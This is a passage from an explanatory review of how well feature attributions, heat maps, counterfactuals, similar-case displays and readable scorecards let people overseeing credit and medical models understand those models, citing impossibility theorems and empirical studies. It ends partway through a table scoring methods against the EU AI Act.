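The survey also stresses that the choice of v strongly affects the values. Suppose a model uses only feature A, and feature B always equals A. One version of SHAP fills in unknown features with values that are typical given the known ones. Knowing B then reveals A, so for a case where both are "yes", each gets 0.25. The more common version, interventional SHAP, ignores the known features when filling in the unknown ones, so A gets 0.5 and B gets 0. An overseer who wants to know which features the model uses needs the interventional version, but it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

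Computing the values can add further error, because even 20 features form more than a million coalitions. The survey describes an algorithm, TreeSHAP, that quickly finds exact values for models made of decision trees, but only for one specific choice of v. For other models, the software usually has to estimate the values from a sample of coalitions.

### LIME and image heat maps

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains a model's output for a single case. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the bank's model on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation. A positive coefficient for the balance means that, among the copies, a higher balance tended to go with a higher score.

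LIME's result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose the bank's score rises sharply at a balance of $14,000 and is flat on either side. If LIME varies the applicant's $4,000 balance by a few thousand dollars, every copy gets the same score and the coefficient is zero. If it varies the balance by up to $20,000, many copies have balances above $14,000 and the coefficient is positive. Both results are correct for the range they cover, but an employee who sees only the coefficient can't tell which range LIME used.

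For images, the features are pixels, and software usually displays their attributions as a heat map, or saliency map, laid over the picture. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with a pixel's brightness. The gradient can be small even for important evidence when the output is near its maximum. Suppose a region of a scan raises a model's logit from 0 to 6, which raises the sigmoid output from 0.5 to 0.998. The slope of the sigmoid at that point is only about 0.0025, so the region looks almost irrelevant on the heat map.

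Integrated Gradients addresses this by starting from a baseline image, often all black, and adding up the gradients along the path to the actual image. Its attributions follow a sum rule like SHAP's, so the region in the example gets the full difference of about 0.5. But it multiplies each pixel's total by that pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the scan always gets zero, even if its darkness is the sign of disease. SmoothGrad, another variant, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image to make the map less speckled.

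A heat map also shows only where the influential pixels are. A bright patch over the lung may mean that the model responded to tissue density, the outline of a rib or a pen mark, and the clinician has to guess which.

### Three readings of a SHAP plot

Günther and colleagues examine how a doctor might read SHAP values from models that predict heart disease. In their example, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. The doctor may also see a dependence plot, which shows each patient as a dot, with age on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value for age on the vertical axis. Most patients aged about 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and the value for a 53-year-old is around zero.

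The doctor may conclude from the value of −0.22 that similar patients of a similar age have similar values. That is justified only if SHAP values are stable, meaning that they vary by no more than a small tolerance among similar patients. By the sum rule, they can be stable only if the predictions are stable too. Günther and colleagues found that SHAP values were unstable in a random forest of 100 trees of unlimited depth. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, people of the same or nearly the same age had both positive and negative values for age, so in such a model the doctor can apply −0.22 only to the one patient.

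The doctor may also conclude from the plot that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were ten years older, since the SHAP value at 53 is higher than at 43, and that predicted risk generally rises with age, because the values do. Both conclusions require the model to be additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. For example, a points system that adds points for age to points for blood pressure is additive. In an additive model, the SHAP value of age depends on age alone. The two-feature model above is not additive, because the SHAP value of "yes" for A is 0.375 when B is "yes" and 0.125 when B is "no".

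Günther and colleagues show how the plot can mislead when additivity fails. For a patient and the 50 nearest neighbours in a boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees, the SHAP values for age rose with age. But when the researchers varied only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased. The sum rule allows both, because changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features, which the plot for age does not show. If ten more years raised the value for age by 0.2 and lowered the value for chest pain during exercise by 0.3, the prediction would fall by 0.1. Among the patients with such chest pain, the value for that feature varied from 0.3 to 0.5, so something other than the symptom itself was influencing it.

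The argument for dependence plots is that they are often approximately right. Around another patient, the same boosted model was nearly additive, and the plot roughly matched how the prediction changed with age. Günther and colleagues also prove that if each feature's SHAP value depends little on the other features within a region, an additive model approximates the real one there. With d features, and a variance of at most ε in each SHAP value that its own feature doesn't explain, the mean squared error is at most d²ε. For ten features and an ε of 0.0001, this bound is 0.01, or a typical error of up to 0.1 in the prediction. But the misleading plot and the accurate one look alike to the doctor. Telling them apart takes extra tests on the model, and a provider could report the results on an explanation card.

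Even an accurate plot describes the model, not the disease. If the model learned from a hospital where older patients had unusually thorough examinations, the values for age may reflect that thoroughness. Another common misreading, according to Günther and colleagues, is that interventional SHAP reveals real-world causes.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the heart-disease examples reflect a general limit of methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness is their name for the sum rule. Linearity requires that in an additive model each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

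Suppose a bank's score is additive and rises linearly with the account balance. An applicant with an average balance gets a SHAP value of zero for it, because her balance moves her score neither above nor below the baseline. She would also get zero if the score fell linearly with the balance. An overseer therefore can't tell from the zero whether a higher balance would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

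Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to every attribution value and every case. They imagine a user who has to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves near a case, such as "it rises with the balance" and "it falls with the balance", and who sees only the attribution. Specificity is the user's chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. The theorem states that

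specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The proof constructs two models, one for each hypothesis, that behave as required near the case, then changes their behaviour far from it until both have the same attribution. This works because SHAP and Integrated Gradients use a baseline, which makes their attributions depend on the model's behaviour at distant points.

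The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case, although the researchers expect the same result for discrete features with more than a few values. It also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model comes from a family flexible enough to bend in this way. This last assumption holds for ordinary neural networks but not for linear models.

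Specificity and sensitivity here refer to the worst model in each group. Defenders can fairly object that banks don't pick the worst possible model, and that a trained model may behave much better than those in the proof. The first of Bilodeau and colleagues' two answers concerns very simple curves of the form ax^n − x, with a drawn at random. Under their conditions, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time.

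The second is an experiment with normally trained networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 cases per network. They found the right answers by varying one feature by up to 10% of its range and recording the model's output. One task was to judge from the attribution whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and the other was to judge whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The networks were small and the tests concern small changes to one feature, so the results may not carry over to other questions, but they do cover the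 one the bank employee is likely to ask.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. In general, a value of zero doesn't support that conclusion.

Unlike SHAP, the gradient is guaranteed to show correctly whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. However, this guarantee may hold only for changes of a few dollars, and the employee is interested in changes of thousands.

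### When an explanation is informative

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation tells its reader anything about the model beyond the output itself. They start from the premise that faithfulness is too weak a requirement, because an explanation that merely repeats the output is perfectly faithful but useless.

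Their definition starts with F, the set of models the bank might be using, given what the reader already knows. From the score, the reader can rule out every model that would have scored this applicant differently, and from the explanation, every model that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the set of remaining models is less complex than before. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit randomly assigned labels. If the remaining models can still fit random labels as well as before, the reader has learned nothing about how the bank would treat anyone else.

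By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on how it treats people who share at least one exact value with her, such as the same income to the cent. A deep enough tree can isolate those people in small regions and treat everyone else in any way. Gradients are uninformative about the set of all differentiable functions for a similar reason, since a function can change direction immediately next to the case being explained.

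The doctor's three conclusions about heart disease require a model that is both additive and stable. Additivity links the SHAP values to the prediction, and stability links one patient to the next. SHAP recovers the separate functions of an additive model exactly, but the result for deep trees also holds for additive models built from deep trees. If the function for age is jagged, a doctor can't infer its value at 44 from its value at 43.

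The positive results show what a provider could add:

- SHAP is informative about decision trees whose depth is known to be limited.
- Gradients are informative if the provider can state how steep the function gets and how quickly its slope changes.
- SHAP values that come with a stability guarantee are informative even about unlimited trees and all continuous functions, as Günther and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper, provided that the tolerances are small enough.

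Suppose the provider gives the bank the guarantee in the last point, certifying that each of the three SHAP values stays within 0.05 of the applicant's across a stated range of ages, incomes and balances. By the sum rule, everyone in that range has a score within 0.15 of hers, between 0.23 and 0.53. This easily meets the theorem's condition, so the explanation counts as informative. But the approval threshold is 0.50, so the employee still can't tell whether a similar applicant would be refused.

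Günther and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that these explanations give no tangible information for models such as deep neural networks or large random forests, which is somewhat stronger than what their theorems show. The proofs assume continuous features, for which two people almost never share an exact value, but bank data contain many whole numbers and yes/no answers. Real trees also have limited depth because they are trained on a limited number of cases. Limited depth doesn't help the overseer much, though, because the proof for such trees uses at least 2^K sample points for depth K, which is over a million for a depth of 20, and it establishes only that the set of remaining models becomes less complex, not by how much. Even so, a SHAP value is informative only when combined with facts about the model that the value itself doesn't contain.

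Work from 2026 has mostly extended these results. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that with three or more features, two functions can have identical Shapley values even though the best order for adding the features differs between them. It traces the problem to linearity, which lets too many functions share the same values. This is plausible because, as Günther and colleagues (2025) point out, SHAP condenses up to 2^d − 1 averages, one for each coalition of features, into d numbers, where d is the number of features. With ten features, up to 1,023 averages become ten numbers. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs small models, including one with only two features, for which exact SHAP scores are misleading, and adds that popular software worsens the problem by approximating the scores. It also notes that some researchers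 want domain experts to check SHAP's results, though such a check tests whether the results are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the model.

### Disagreement between methods

No single method is reliable, so an obvious precaution is to run several and compare them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan refusal.

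The interviewees didn't expect the numbers to match, because LIME reports coefficients and SHAP reports shares of a difference. They compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that are also in the same position. If one method lists balance, income and age, and another lists income, balance and missed payments, feature agreement is two thirds and rank agreement is zero. Tests with six methods on four real datasets confirmed that explanations often disagree, across different kinds of models and data.

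The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The sample is small, but the clinicians in the intensive care study by Hummel and colleagues would be unlikely to do better, since most of them know little about machine learning.

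Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including LIME, gradients and a common version of SHAP, all approximate the model with a simpler function. They differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure the approximation's error. Two conflicting explanations may therefore both be correct because they describe different approximations, much as LIME gave two correct coefficients for the account balance. Knowing these differences helps a developer, but an overseer who sees two ranked lists without that information still has no way to choose between them.

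*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them to an adjustable degree. It takes no side in the debate about the value of explanations, and treats them as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. Agreement would spare overseers some confusion, but it would not show that the explanations are faithful, because two methods can miss the same things.

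Some disagreement between explanations comes from the models, and no explanation method can remove it. If a bank trains a model twice using two nearly interchangeable features, such as income and income tax, it may get two equally accurate versions, one that relies mainly on income and one that relies mainly on tax. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between the two, so it isn't stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it is incomplete and leaves the two features unranked. An overseer should therefore give little weight to the order of two features that usually move together, since it may reverse after a routine update that barely changes the model's scores.

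### Attributions that hide a feature

A dishonest provider can make LIME and SHAP hide a model's use of a feature, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2020. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, so a provider can build a model that decides by a sensitive feature for realistic applicants and by a harmless one for the unrealistic combinations of features that the explanation software generates. The explanation then mostly reflects the harmless rule, although the model applies the discriminatory one to real people. Günther and colleagues described the same weakness mathematically in 2025. When real data occupy only a small part of the possible inputs, changing the model outside that part changes its interventional SHAP values but none of its predictions on real data.

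Outsiders may struggle to catch such a provider. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor, or a group of users, who collect many decisions with their explanations and check them for consistency. The paper proves bounds on how many queries this takes, and the results are not encouraging. A bank employee who sees one case at a time has far less information than such an auditor.

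The attack has to be deliberate, and most providers have no reason to attempt it. But because it is possible, the employee can't take a SHAP value near zero for gender as evidence that the model ignores gender. Given the results of Bilodeau and colleagues, he couldn't do so even if the provider were honest.

### Checking whether heat maps reflect the model

A method could produce a convincing heat map of a face, with the eyes and nose highlighted, simply by highlighting the middle of every image. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a "sanity check" to detect such methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the tester replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting with those closest to the output, and compares the new heat map with the original after each step. Randomizing the parameters erases what the network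 learned, so a heat map that reflects the model should change completely. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produced much the same map as before. A method that merely traces the edges in a picture will do that, since the edges don't depend on the model.

Developers now use the check to defend newer methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports that randomising all the blocks of its image classifier greatly changed the heat maps. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) tested its method on a face recognition network with random parameters and got meaningless maps, which is the desired result. The criticism of 2018 therefore doesn't apply to every heat map. But passing the check shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, and such a map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

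Other tests check whether a heat map marks the right pixels by altering those pixels and measuring how much the output changes. Hooker and colleagues removed the marked pixels, retrained the model without them, and found that several methods did about as well as a random ranking. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, describes this result and the rebuttal that replacing pixels with a fixed value, such as black, creates unnatural images, which may be enough to lower the output. Later tests use more realistic replacements. The study adds that results also depend on the size of the altered patches and on whether the tester tracks the model's confidence in its own prediction or in the true answer. A hospital can therefore learn little from a provider's claim that its heat maps passed a faithfulness test unless it also has these details.

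Heat maps can still help catch a model that relies on the wrong evidence, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, if the user knows what to look for. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also help when the user doesn't know. They trained image models to rely on artificial cues they had added to the data, then examined whether explanations would reveal those cues. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model didn't use. A heat map that shows nothing suspicious is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on the right features, and a suspicious one needs a further test.

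Several studies reviewed by Günther and colleagues (2025) found that gradients are noisy for ordinary image networks but often make sense to people when the network was trained to resist small changes in the input. This fits Günther and colleagues' theorem that gradients are informative when a function can't change too quickly. A hospital that wants usable heat maps may therefore need a different model, not just a different explanation method.

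### Attributions as leads to follow up

The case for using attributions is strongest in debugging. A developer who finds a patient's identification number near the top of a SHAP ranking has reason to suspect an error in the training data, and can remove the number, retrain the model and see what changes. A false lead wastes only a few hours. Developers can also examine attributions for thousands of cases and inspect the model itself. None of the theorems undermines this use, because the developer doesn't rely on the attribution alone.

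An overseer can use attributions in the same way if the system lets him follow them up. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a specific question by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. This can take many runs when the question involves many features. They calculate that it takes about 20,000 runs to find out with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, even if the output can't change faster than the input. The bank employee needs only one run, with the corrected balance, to find out what the score would have been with the transferred savings still in the account.

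## Counterfactuals, similar cases and models simple enough to read

The note that the system would have approved the applicant with $14,000 in her account is a counterfactual explanation. It describes a nearby input for which the model would have given a different output or, in the strict sense, the nearest such input. It is easier to understand than a SHAP value, and the employee can confirm it by running the model once with $14,000 in the balance field. But it describes only one imaginary applicant, and the software's settings determine which one.

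Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as an optimisation problem:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ a candidate counterfactual, y′ the score it should reach, and d the distance between the two. The software looks for the x′ that makes the sum smallest, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

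d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. Dividing by it makes dollars comparable with years, and adding up absolute differences favours answers that change only a few features.

### How the settings change the answer

Suppose the applicant would reach the threshold with either $10,000 more in her account or $12,000 more in yearly income. The balance is the smaller change in dollars, so a note based on dollars would mention the balance. If the median absolute deviation (MAD) is $5,000 for balances and $15,000 for incomes, dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 2 and 0.8, and the note would mention her income instead. If the bank then marks income as unchangeable, because applicants can't easily raise their own pay, the note would mention the balance again. Each of these notes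 is true, but none shows that the balance was the only reason for the refusal or that her income was high enough.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their entrance exam score and their race. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. The answers for two students depended heavily on the distance measure:

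| Distance measure | Student with GPA 3.3, exam 28.0, Black | Student with GPA 2.7, exam 18.3, white |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, raw units | GPA 5.3, exam 28.9, white | GPA 8.4, exam 20.6, white |
| Squared differences, adjusted for spread | GPA 3.4, exam 33.4, white | GPA 2.9, exam 34.1, white |
| Absolute differences divided by MAD | GPA 3.3, exam 33.5, white | GPA 2.7, exam 34.9, white |

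With raw units, the software tended to change the GPA, which has a much smaller range than the exam score, and for another student it produced a GPA of −1.6. It also gave race meaningless values such as −0.3 until the researchers restricted race to the two values in the data. With that restriction, every counterfactual for a Black student changed the student's race, which shows that the network's predictions depend on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race or gender unchanged is not evidence that the model doesn't use that attribute, because it describes only one of many ways to change the output.

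Even with fixed settings, the search can end at different local minima depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering the resulting counterfactuals as a varied set. A set is probably better for the employee than a single note, because seeing "$14,000 in the account" beside "$62,000 in income" makes it harder to mistake either for the only reason.

The formula also treats features as independent. If the applicant borrowed $10,000 to fill her account, her debts would rise too, and the note doesn't cover that case. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit, partly because one intended use is checking a file for errors, and a typing error in one field doesn't change the others. This use suits an overseer well, because if the employee finds that the balance should have read $14,000, he knows that the error changed the outcome.

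### Three assumptions about the $14,000

The applicant, however, wants to act on the note. In Günther and colleagues' example, she expects that a raise to $55,000 will let her save $5,000 a year, so that she has the missing $10,000 at age 34. Her plan relies on assumptions about the model that the employee is likely to make too.

She assumes that a higher balance would also work, but that may be false if the bank uses a random forest. Each tree groups applicants using its own cut-offs, so the range of approved balances can have gaps. If several past customers with balances around $16,000 defaulted, enough trees may score that balance low that the forest approves her at $14,000 but refuses her at $16,000. An employee who learns that she moved $12,000 to another bank last week therefore can't conclude from the note that the transfer explains the refusal. He has to run the model with $16,000,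 the balance she would have had without the transfer.

She also assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. The note describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $14,000. By the time she reapplies, she will be 34 and earn $55,000. If enough trees have a cut-off at the age of 33, she may fall outside the approved box even though she did what the bank suggested.

Finally, she may assume that similar applicants get the same advice, for instance everyone aged 30 to 35 who earns $45,000 to $55,000 and has less than $5,000. The employee could make this mistake with the next file. If the boundary is irregular, an extra $10,000 may move one applicant into the approved region but leave another, who earns $2,000 less, just outside it.

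Günther and colleagues define the three properties for a score f, a threshold t, an applicant x₀ and a counterfactual x_C:

- **Monotonicity** in a feature means that the score stays at or above t however far that feature increases beyond x_C.
- **Stability of the counterfactual** means that there is a box around x_C, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which every score is at least t.
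- **Stability around the input** means that there is a box around x₀ in which the model refuses everyone but would approve them after the same change, so that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)).

Their two theorems concern continuous scoring functions. Both use the definition of an informative explanation from their earlier paper, which requires the explanation to narrow down how the model could treat other people. According to Theorem 1, a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is not informative, and monotonicity alone doesn't make it informative. According to Theorem 2, either kind of stability is enough to make it informative.

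The proofs use the fact that a continuous function can pass through any finite number of points, so knowing that the model approves one imaginary applicant puts no limit on its scores for any finite group of other people. Monotonicity extends her approval only to people with exactly her age and income and a higher balance. These people lie on a line, and with continuous features, the chance that another applicant falls exactly on it is zero. A box has width in every direction, so real applicants can fall inside it.

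Theorem 2 doesn't set a minimum width for the box. If a continuous score at x_C is even slightly above the threshold, some box exists, though it may cover only a few cents and a few days. The employee benefits only if the provider tells him the box's limits. For a single decision tree, the provider can read them off the splits that lead to the decision. In Günther and colleagues' example from German credit data, a tree refuses an applicant without savings but would approve her with savings of 100 DM. The approval also holds for higher savings, but only as long as she doesn't open a checking account, a condition that the counterfactual doesn't reveal.

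A counterfactual can also be informative because of how the software chose it. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), Günther and colleagues show that "strong" counterfactuals are informative even for arbitrarily deep trees, while "weak" ones are not. If the employee knows that x_C is the nearest approved point to the applicant, he also knows that the model refuses everyone closer. But *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that for several types of counterfactual, checking whether a proposed answer qualifies is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every model. Some of these questions are easier for decision trees and for functions that only rise or only fall.

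### Similar past cases

The screen could show real past customers instead of an imaginary applicant, with a message such as "These three resemble her most, and two of them defaulted." Some models base their predictions on such cases, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives k-nearest neighbours as the standard example. If such a model uses the ten closest past customers and four of them repaid, the score is 0.4, and a list of the ten is a complete explanation.

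Software that explains a neural network's prediction by showing similar cases has to choose those cases afterwards, because the network doesn't decide by looking them up. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, describe the usual procedure. The software runs the new case and all the training cases through the network and records the values in the last layer before the final classification, for example 512 numbers per case. It then computes the distance between the new case's numbers and those of each training case. To justify a prediction, it shows the closest training case with the predicted label. To leave the decision to the person, it shows the closest case from each class and hides the prediction.

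Images that the network treats as similar may not look similar to a person. Training rewards the network for separating the classes, so two images end up close together if they contain the same evidence for "moth", even if they differ in everything a person would notice. That evidence can be a pattern people can't see. Conversely, two X-rays that look almost identical to a doctor can be far apart for the model.

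Liu and colleagues trained one network on both class labels and people's judgements about which of two images is closer to a third. They warn against choosing the examples with a second model that imitates human judgements of similarity, because the examples would then come from a different model than the prediction and would persuade people without justifying the prediction. Laypeople who saw examples from the jointly trained network classified chest X-rays for pneumonia with 79.1% accuracy, which the paper reports as 15.3% higher than with examples from an ordinary network. The choice of similarity measure can therefore matter a great deal, though the result doesn't establish that trained radiologists would benefit.

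An overseer who is shown similar cases should first find out how the software measured similarity. If it compared cases using the network's last layer, a match that looks odd may be a sign that the model relies on something unexpected. If it compared only ages and incomes, the matches give information about past customers but not about the model.

### Models that people can read directly

All these aids try to make up for a model that is too complex to read. The alternative is to use a model that isn't. Rule lists, small decision trees and additive models can be short enough for a person to follow from the inputs to the output. Additive models score each feature separately, though some include a few terms for pairs of features. Credit scorecards are additive, and *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes that they are widely used in the industry.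 *FasterRisk* (2022), named after an algorithm that learns such scorecards from data, includes one that predicts loan default:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Months since the last credit inquiry: −8 or less | −4 |
| Months since the last credit inquiry: 0 or less | +2 |
| Satisfactory credit accounts: 12 or fewer | +2 |
| External risk estimate: 70 or less | +3 |
| External risk estimate: 79 or less | +3 |

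| Total | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 6.7% | 13.2% | 18.2% | 24.4% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 75.5% | 86.8% |

An applicant with an external risk estimate of 75, ten satisfactory accounts and an inquiry three months ago gets 3 points for the estimate, 2 for the accounts and none for the inquiry. Her total of 5 points gives a predicted risk of 50%. With 13 accounts, she would have a total of 3 points and a risk of 32%. With an estimate of 80 or more instead, she would have 2 points and a risk of 24.4%. Her age and income make no difference, because the scorecard doesn't contain them. The employee can answer any "what if" question this way, including the questions that a counterfactual leaves open about $20,000 or another applicant.

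Even models of a type considered interpretable can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that popular additive models such as the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) can learn curves so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or compare them with what they know about the subject. Koike restricts each pair of features to one simple bell-shaped surface. On six benchmarks, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

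### Rudin's argument and the dispute over accuracy

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation of a complex model can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when.

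Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a learned list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the short list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false predictions. The short list also makes errors in the inputs less likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A judge who reads the list can also see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

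Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of accounts. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped her team correct the data, which improved performance much more. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

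Her critics reply that some patterns are complicated. The survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) accepts that complex models aren't always more accurate, but says they can be when the underlying relationship is complex and there are enough varied data to learn it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features in combination.

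The reply is much stronger for text and images, where a single word or pixel means little by itself. A hospital can't replace a network that detects tumours on scans with a five-line scorecard, because a scorecard of pixels would be inaccurate and unreadable. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she maintains that developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy.

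For tabular data, recent evidence mostly supports her. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate than readable models, but only by a limited amount. Another study in the review found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability in public-policy applications, although it also found that readable models weren't inherently easier to explain. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models, provides strong evidence against a general trade-off. It also tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. On the 79 classification datasets, no method was consistently best, and the features of a dataset didn't reliably predict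 which would perform best. Because these tests compared readable models only with each other, they can't show what a bank would lose by giving up a complex model. They do suggest that a poor result from one readable model isn't enough reason for a bank to stop trying others.

The loss therefore has to be measured for each task. In credit scoring, where the data are tabular and scorecards are already common, it seems reasonable to expect a provider that uses an unreadable model to show how much the extra complexity improves the results.

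### What a readable model leaves open

An overseer who can read a model perfectly knows what it does with its inputs, but not whether the inputs are right. In the *FasterRisk* scorecard, −8 is a code for a missing value. An applicant with no recorded inquiry meets both of the first two conditions and gets −4 + 2 = −2 points. If someone deleted the inquiry from the file of the applicant with 5 points, her total would fall to 3 and her predicted risk from 50% to 32%. The employee can see this effect, which he couldn't with a neural network, but he needs the original records to check whether the value should be missing. Another organisation calculates the external risk estimate, which contributes up to 6 points, and the scorecard doesn't show how.

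The rules are not necessarily causal either. The scorecard adds points for a recent credit inquiry, probably because people who are short of money apply for more credit. Avoiding inquiries would improve an applicant's score without making her any more able to repay. *FasterRisk* also contains alternative scorecards for predicting whether people open a bank account after a marketing call. Two performed identically on the training and test data to the precision reported, but one used an employment indicator where the other used the rate at which employment was changing. Each scorecard fully describes its own calculation but does not show which factor matters to customers. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) similarly reports that additive models with similar accuracy can have quite different curves.

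Overseers also can't tell from the rules alone whether a model is fair. The three-rule list visibly treats young men differently from young women, but checking whether it makes more mistakes about one racial group requires data on outcomes, which the list doesn't contain. Rudin notes that age and criminal history were correlated with race in all of her datasets, so a model can produce racial differences without using race. Intuition about which features are fair is a poor guide. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which relying mainly on features that people considered fair made the algorithms slightly more racist and less accurate.

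### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

A provider that keeps a complex model has to choose among explanation methods. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to rank ten methods that work with any type of model. They rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups:

- **Faithfulness**: the explanation includes only features that matter, leaves out none that do, and covers the model's full reasoning.
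- **Robustness**: it stays similar for similar inputs and is hard to manipulate.
- **Complexity**: it is short, and it has the right level of detail.

A legal expert among the three then decided which properties each part of the Act requires. In the expert's reading, Articles 13 and 14 require robustness and most aspects of faithfulness but set no limit on length. Article 86, which gives the affected person a right to an explanation, also requires brevity. The formula divides each rating by 5, weights it by how strongly the law requires the property (1 for mandatory, 0.75 for preferable, 0.5 for partial), and averages the results within each group and then across the groups.

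For Articles 13 and 14, SHAP came first. Its faithfulness score is (0.75 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6) / 2.5 = 0.88, its robustness score is 0.80, and the average is 0.84. The paper lists only the top three overall, but the same formula gives the results for LIME and for DiCE, a common program for generating counterfactuals:

| | Only features that matter | None left out | Full reasoning | Stable | Hard to manipulate | Articles 13–14 |
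|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
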